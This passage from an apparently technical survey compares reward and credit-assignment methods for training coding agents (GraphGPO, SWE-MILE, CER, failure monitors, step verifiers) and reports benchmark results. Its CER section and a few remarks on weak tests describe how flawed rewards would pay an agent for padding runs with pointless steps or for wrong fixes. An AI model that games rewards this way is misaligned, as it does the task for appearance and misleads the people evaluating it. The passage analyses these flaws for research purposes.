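GiGPO rewards opening the wrong item because the attempt eventually succeeded. GraphGPO treats that step as a detour because the wrong item is three steps from a purchase and the right one is one step away. GraphGPO can also reward a good step in a failed attempt if the step leads to a state from which another attempt succeeded.

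These comparisons work well where states recur. In ALFWorld, a household game, Feng and colleagues found that over 65% of states appeared more than once. Cheng and colleagues found that early in training on ALFWorld, 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress and 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not, so the final result was a misleading measure of individual steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO reached 77.9% success on ALFWorld, GiGPO 90.9% and GraphGPO 92.7%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a different Qwen model scored 67.1% with GRPO, 76.9% with GiGPO and 87.0% with GraphGPO. *Back to the Definition* (2026) uses a similar graph to estimate each step's advantage and reports better results than GraphGPO on several agent benchmarks.

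Repositories rarely return to the same state, because agents write different code. Feng and colleagues had already noted that GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO if no state repeats. To test both methods on coding agents, Cui and colleagues reduced the state to the number of fail-to-pass tests that pass, the number of pass-to-pass tests that pass, the relevant files a search has listed, and the relevant files the agent has read. The rival methods therefore also used the hidden tests during training and needed their own shadow sandboxes.

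This short description produces more matches but omits important differences. Two agents that have each fixed two of four tests count as in the same state, even if they fixed different ones. Running the repository's tests at step 5 of the repair leaves all four items unchanged, so GraphGPO treats it as a wasted step. GraphGPO would give more credit for making the second edit immediately, before the agent had seen which test it had broken.

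### Six ways to train the same agent

To compare methods on bug repair, Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 1,952 Python tasks, using the same tools, number of attempts and general settings for every method. The comparison included SWE-TRACE's rubric reward and the gated step rewards of Sun and colleagues. The table gives resolve rates in percent, averaged over four attempts per task, and the average number of turns.

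| Training | Verified | Turns | Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, test results only | 58.2 | 113.5 | 33.9 | 111.6 |
| Gated step rewards | 57.9 | 107.4 | 34.1 | 114.1 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 117.3 | 36.6 | 120.6 |
| GiGPO | 58.4 | 93.5 | 34.7 | 91.2 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9 | 91.4 | 35.1 | 89.7 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 78.4 |

The agent trained with SWE-MILE scored 5.6 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the one trained with GRPO, and 3.3 points higher than SWE-TRACE, the next-best method. It also took the fewest turns of any trained agent. On Verified, it wrote about 25,800 tokens per attempt, compared with 47,400 for the untrained model.

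SWE-MILE also reimplemented all the competing methods, two of them from written descriptions because no code was available. Its version of SWE-TRACE used an existing Qwen3.8 model to write the rubrics and judge the attempts, instead of training models for these jobs. That version gained 2.3 points over GRPO on Verified and 2.7 on Pro, about as much as the rubric score had added for Han and colleagues' own agents, so the substitution doesn't seem to have put SWE-TRACE at a disadvantage.

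All the scores may be slightly high, since Cui and colleagues evaluated the agents after every five training updates and reported the best result. The shorter attempts may also be partly due to how SWE-MILE rewarded attempts that reached the turn or context limit but still passed the tests. It reduced the reward more the earlier the code had first passed, so an agent that finished its repair at turn 50 and kept working until turn 200 received 0.25 instead of 1. In the version trained on outcomes alone, such attempts always received 0.6.

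On whole-repository tasks, the researchers trained a larger Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters.

| Training | Doc2Repo, 50 tasks | NL2Repo-Bench, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| GRPO | 51.3 | 28.0 |
| SWE-TRACE | 51.9 | 30.9 |
| GraphGPO | 52.4 | 30.1 |
| SWE-MILE | 54.7 | 33.1 |

Both benchmarks have so few tasks that leads of around two points could easily be luck. But SWE-MILE came first on all four benchmarks, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the overall result. Its agent is still far behind frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, which Cui and colleagues list at 75.3 on NL2Repo-Bench.

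### What the parts contribute

Cui and colleagues also trained versions of SWE-MILE with single parts removed.

| Version | Verified | Turns | Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 78.4 |
| No navigation measure | 62.0 | 87.3 | 38.0 | 87.8 |
| No backward credit | 61.4 | 94.4 | 38.3 | 89.2 |
| No test measure | 60.7 | 96.4 | 35.8 | 95.7 |
| No step rewards for progress | 59.4 | 115.5 | 34.7 | 115.6 |

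The progress rewards account for 4.4 of the 5.6 points gained over GRPO on Verified. The rest comes from other differences, such as how the two methods compare final results. Running the hidden tests contributes the most. A reward for finding the right files helps even when used alone, and cuts the number of turns by a sixth.

Removing backward credit lowers the score on Verified by 2.4 points, more than removing the navigation measure does. Backward credit departs from the theorem but seems to help in practice. One likely reason is that without it, reproducing a bug or running the tests never earns a reward, because neither changes the code or reveals a new relevant file.

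When the researchers raised the weight of either measure, results first improved and then got worse, and too much weight on the tests did more damage than too much on navigation. They suspect that strong step rewards discourage exploration. Another possible cause is that the test reward can outweigh the penalty for failing. If the test measure had a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, the first edit in the example would earn 0.64, which is more than the 0.533 an attempt loses by failing when half of the 16 attempts succeed. Training would then reinforce an incomplete repair even on a task that the agent often solves.

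### Tests that are available only in training

Cui and colleagues criticize learned step rewards because a model's estimate isn't tied to a verified change in the repository and running the model takes time and computation. They also object that hand-written rules mostly measure whether the agent uses its tools properly. Their experiments support these criticisms only in part. SWE-TRACE, which uses a language model as judge, did better on bug repair than either state-matching method, although both used real test results. SWE-TRACE also scores whole attempts in training, and the comparison includes no critic trained to score single steps, such as the one Zainullina and colleagues built.

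*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instead uses a fixed model to judge whether each step made progress, which requires no hidden tests during the attempt. Such a model could recognize a useful test run that leaves the code unchanged. But the method has its own bias, because it compares each step with all the steps in a group of attempts. If one kind of action usually gets good scores, training reinforces it everywhere, even where it is useless.

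A larger limitation is that SWE-MILE can't guide an agent through a new issue. It needs the hidden tests and a list of relevant files, and a developer who reports a new bug has neither. It can therefore help an agent only by changing its weights during training. SWE-MILE's measurements could instead serve as labels for a process reward model, which would learn to predict them from the issue and the history. Cui and colleagues did not try this, though the training run described above produced about 30 times as many steps as SWE-Shepherd had labels.

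Errors in the tests also cause errors in the step rewards. Zeng and colleagues cite the review that led to SWE-bench Verified, in which annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. Partial credit reduces some of these errors. If one of four target tests requires a function name that isn't in the issue, as in the pylint task, a correct fix under another name still earns 0.15 for the three tests it passes. If all four tests require the name, the fix earns nothing, and a later edit that happens to use the right name earns the entire reward. Tests that are too weak reward a wrong fix as soon as the agent makes it.

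Even sound tests differ in importance, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. If three target tests check minor variations of one behavior and the fourth checks the main reported fault, an agent that fixes only the variations scores 0.75. *CodeLift* groups related tests and weights the groups, so that several tests of the same behavior don't automatically count several times.

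## Forecasting the result before the run ends, autumn 2026

SWE-MILE measures progress with hidden tests, so it can't guide an agent through a newly reported bug. In September 2026, Yao and colleagues tried to forecast the test result instead. In their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), a language model reads the issue, the steps so far and the current changes to the code, and estimates which unfinished attempts will succeed. CER was useful for comparing attempts that had run for the same number of steps. But when the researchers tried it as a process reward model, its scores rose as an attempt got longer, whether or not the attempt was going well.

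### Comparing attempts cut at the same step

Like SWE-TRACE, CER scores an attempt by weighted criteria from a rubric written for the issue. But CER's model writes the rubric after reading the competing attempts, so it can choose criteria on which they differ. For a Django bug that put database results in the wrong order, one criterion was whether the agent had run code that exposed the faulty query. The judge must cite evidence from the attempt for every score.

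To search for a fix, CER works in rounds of 20 steps:

1. The agent writes eight continuations, starting from the issue in the first round and from the best attempts so far in later rounds.
2. CER retrieves six lessons from other tasks about which evidence to trust. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these lessons from cases where the judge had ranked most pairs of attempts wrongly, and the researchers kept a lesson only if it improved the ranking.
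3. The judge writes one rubric for all the continuations, scores them, and adds criteria to break ties.
4. CER drops any continuation that scores worse than the attempt it extends, and keeps the best of the rest.

After the last round, the agent finishes only the selected attempt. Extending one attempt in several directions again requires copying a container in the middle of a run.

The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified in percent, with millions of tokens per task in brackets.

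| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.6 (3.2) | 64.5 (0.6) |
| OpenHands critic from 2025, after 60 steps | 60.4 (7.9) | 63.4 (4.1) |
| Best rival, reading eight finished attempts | 63.4 (26.0) | 69.4 (5.4) |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8 (4.0) | 68.6 (1.9) |
| CER, 60 steps | 67.6 (9.1) | 71.4 (5.0) |
| Perfect choice among eight finished attempts | 76.2 (25.2) | 78.6 (5.1) |

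The OpenHands result comes from one of the few tests of that critic on unfinished attempts. At every cutoff from 20 to 80 steps, the critic's choices were within two points of a random pick, but neither agent in the test resembled the one that produced its training data.

CER's best results depend less on forecasting than they appear to in the table. By step 60, at least one Qwen candidate was finished on 483 of the 500 tasks, so the judge was often reading completed work. CER also directs the search, while its rivals choose among eight independent attempts. The results at step 20 are a better test of forecasting. On the 386 tasks where every Qwen candidate was still unfinished at that point, CER's choice succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the best rival. On the 453 such tasks for Nemotron, CER was ahead by 62.9% to 61.1%. Both gaps could be due to chance, so CER's early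 forecasts were about as useful as the rival's judgments of finished attempts.

Seeing the attempts side by side helped the judge most at this early stage. When the judge scored each continuation separately, the 20-step result for Qwen on a sample of 100 tasks fell from 73% to 65%. Yao and colleagues think early forecasts work because agents often correct small errors but rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a bug.

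### Training on the first forty steps

Early forecasts can also reduce the compute needed for training, because the agent doesn't have to finish each attempt. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 Verified tasks, stopping every attempt at step 40. They used rubric scores instead of test results as the reward. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the rubrics by comparing earlier attempts with known test results. The researchers repeated the experiment with three splits of the benchmark.

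The trained agents solved 51.6% of the test tasks on average, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on full attempts and test results, and 44.5% before training. CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, partly because its attempts averaged 37 turns instead of 60. It also skipped only 9.9% of the groups of attempts, while training on test results had to discard or resample 34.3% because all the attempts in each of those groups received the same reward.

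These savings don't account for the earlier attempts or for writing the rubrics. The lead of 1.9 points is also uncertain, since the published error bars cover repeated evaluations of the trained agents but not repeated training runs. During training, the rubric scores ranked the more successful of two attempts higher in only 60.9% of pairs, counting ties as wrong. The rewards may still have helped because they distinguished attempts with identical test results.

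Stopping even earlier gave worse results. On one of the three splits, agents trained on the first 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps solved 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7% of the test tasks. In a sample of 500 attempts, the median first edit came at step 22 and the median first check of an edit at step 28, so with the shorter cutoffs the judge often received neither.

### A score that rises with every step

A process reward model also has to compare different points in the same run, since a step's reward is often the change in score it causes. To test whether CER could do this, Yao and colleagues took one Nemotron attempt at each of the 500 Verified tasks and scored it every 10 steps up to step 100. The judge scored each attempt separately, with the same six lessons every time.

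The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final results being predicted were the same throughout. Failed attempts must have scored highly too, because about 59% of Nemotron's attempts succeed, and even if every success had scored 1 at step 100, the failures would have averaged 0.64. The predictions also became less accurate, with the cross-entropy loss rising from 0.755 to 3.514. Always predicting 0.50 would give a loss of 0.693, so even at step 10 the scores were worse as probabilities than a constant guess.

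In an invented example, these scores are used as rewards, and each step earns the change in the score. The score equals the real chance of success plus 0.005 for every step taken, which is close to the average rise in the experiment. Three attempts each start with a 0.40 chance of success.

| Attempt | Steps | Chance of success afterwards | Score afterwards | Total reward | Total without the bias |
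|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| The same work, then 40 pointless steps | 60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Harmful work for 20 steps, then 80 pointless steps | 100 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.40 | −0.10 |

Each pointless step earns 0.005, so training would encourage the agent to keep going. The third attempt lowers its chance of success but still earns more than the first. Comparing the attempts at the same step removes this bias. After 20 steps, all three scores include the same extra 0.10, so the two useful attempts lead the third by the correct 0.30.

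Subtracting 0.005 per step would fix this example, but the drift in a real judge's scores may vary by task and by stage of the repair. Yao and colleagues suggest grouping or calibrating the scores by step, which would require a group of attempts at every step. They conclude that CER in its current form can compare candidates at a fixed length but can't serve as a general process reward model.

### Early signs of failure

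Yao and colleagues also tested a much simpler predictor, the share of the gold patch's files that an agent had touched so far. Across one attempt per Verified task by the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, this share predicted success only weakly, and only after step 20, with AUC peaking at 0.608 at step 25. In failed attempts, the agent often reaches the right files and then makes the wrong change. Rewards for finding relevant files can still help in training, as they did in SWE-MILE, because an agent has to find the code before it can fix it.

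*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor to predict after each step whether the run will fail. The monitor also learned to predict how many of the fail-to-pass tests the current code would pass. Hidden test results provided the labels for this second target during training, but the monitor can run without them. With a 9-billion-parameter agent and a false-alarm limit of 5%, adding the second target raised the share of failing runs caught from 35.5% to 41.7%. It made no improvement at a limit of 25%.

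Step count alone was a useful warning of failure. On Qwen 3.6 27B, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs, and a rule that only counted steps caught 19.8%. At a 25% false-alarm rate, they caught 68.3% and 50.9%, respectively. Long runs fail more often, which makes the rising scores in the CER test especially misleading.

Stopping a bad run is only useful if the agent does something better with the time. When Wang and colleagues restarted the stopped runs from scratch at the 25% setting, the resolve rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. It reached 71.8% when the new attempt could inspect and reuse the old one's edits, but this used 43.8% more tokens than a single run.

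### Judging the result with hindsight

Even a verifier that reads a whole attempt can misjudge the outcome. In October 2026, Hu and Chong reported results for their reasoning verifier, SWE-Critix, on each of three collections of tasks. The table gives these results in percent.

| Collection | Attempts | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "solved" | Successes recognized | Failures recognized |
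|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 51.8 |
| SWE-rebench | 11,872 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| SWE-smith | 25,727 | 81.5 | 66.1 | 92.2 | 60.8 |
| All | 43,445 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 85.2 | 64.1 |

Always answering "solved" would beat the verifier on R2E-Gym. The verifier still does better than a random guesser that answers "solved" equally often, which would be right only 54% of the time. Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym's smaller share of the data may explain the weak result. The verifier clearly beats the constant answer on the other two collections, but it misses 39% of the failures on SWE-smith.

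All the attempts came from one model in one scaffold, so the results may be worse for other agents. A stronger verifier might also produce better forecasts from the same attempts.

### Testing models against human step labels

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Traverse, a benchmark with human labels on individual steps of coding attempts. It includes 600 attempts at SWE-bench tasks, and 306 of the attempts contain a mistake. A step counts as a mistake if it commits the agent to something, was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any route to a solution. Reading a file is not a mistake in itself, but the reasoning the agent writes beforehand can be.

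Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each attempt. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether an attempt contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. These figures also cover attempts outside software engineering. The next table shows six models' results on the SWE-bench attempts, in percent.

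| Model | Exact first mistake | Within three steps | Faulty attempts flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 70.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 82.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 73.6 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 31.7 | 66.0 |

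No model found the exact step in more than 27% of the faulty attempts. Even deciding whether an attempt contained a mistake was hard. Flagging every attempt would score 67.5 on F1, which combines the last two columns, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 69.9. The models seem to have less trouble recognizing what an agent is doing. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), model judges and human annotators agreed on the type of action in 92.7% to 99.0% of cases on SWE-bench.

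Rahman and colleagues used human labels to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that judges every step. For faulty attempts, its main reward is the share of correct steps it recognizes multiplied by the share of mistakes it recognizes. Calling every step correct therefore scores zero on that part of the reward, whereas it would score 0.5 if the two shares were averaged. When Scout chose among attempts by three agents on Verified, it reached 78.0%, about the same as the untrained scorer with a 20-letter scale on the same collection.

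### Whether the labeled step cost the agent its success

A step that looks wrong to a person may have little effect on the result. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured steps' effects by restarting an agent from many points in its own failed attempts. They replayed the recorded commands in fresh containers and rejected any replay whose outputs or files differed from the original. This worked for 74% of the attempts they tried. They ran about 331 continuations for each of 47 failed attempts by Qwen 3.6 27B. The seven-step example used invented numbers for this kind of measurement.

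Four OpenAI models then marked the first mistake, following the Traverse instructions. Shen and colleagues estimated the agent's chance of success before and after 95 of the marked steps. It did not fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 0.20 or more at only four. Each estimate used 16 continuations, so the standard error of the difference can be as large as 0.18, and some small drops may have been missed. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful attempts, while a human annotator reported a mistake in only one. However, the chance of success also did not fall at five of the ten human-marked steps that the researchers measured.

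In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. In 35 attempts, the largest drop came at or before the first edit, often when the agent read some code and adopted a wrong explanation. A judge looking for visible errors can easily miss that moment.

Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the point where a fresh attempt became clearly better than continuing would raise the success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the steps the judges marked would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. Even repeated restarts don't reliably identify a single decisive step. In simulations based on the measured attempts, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.
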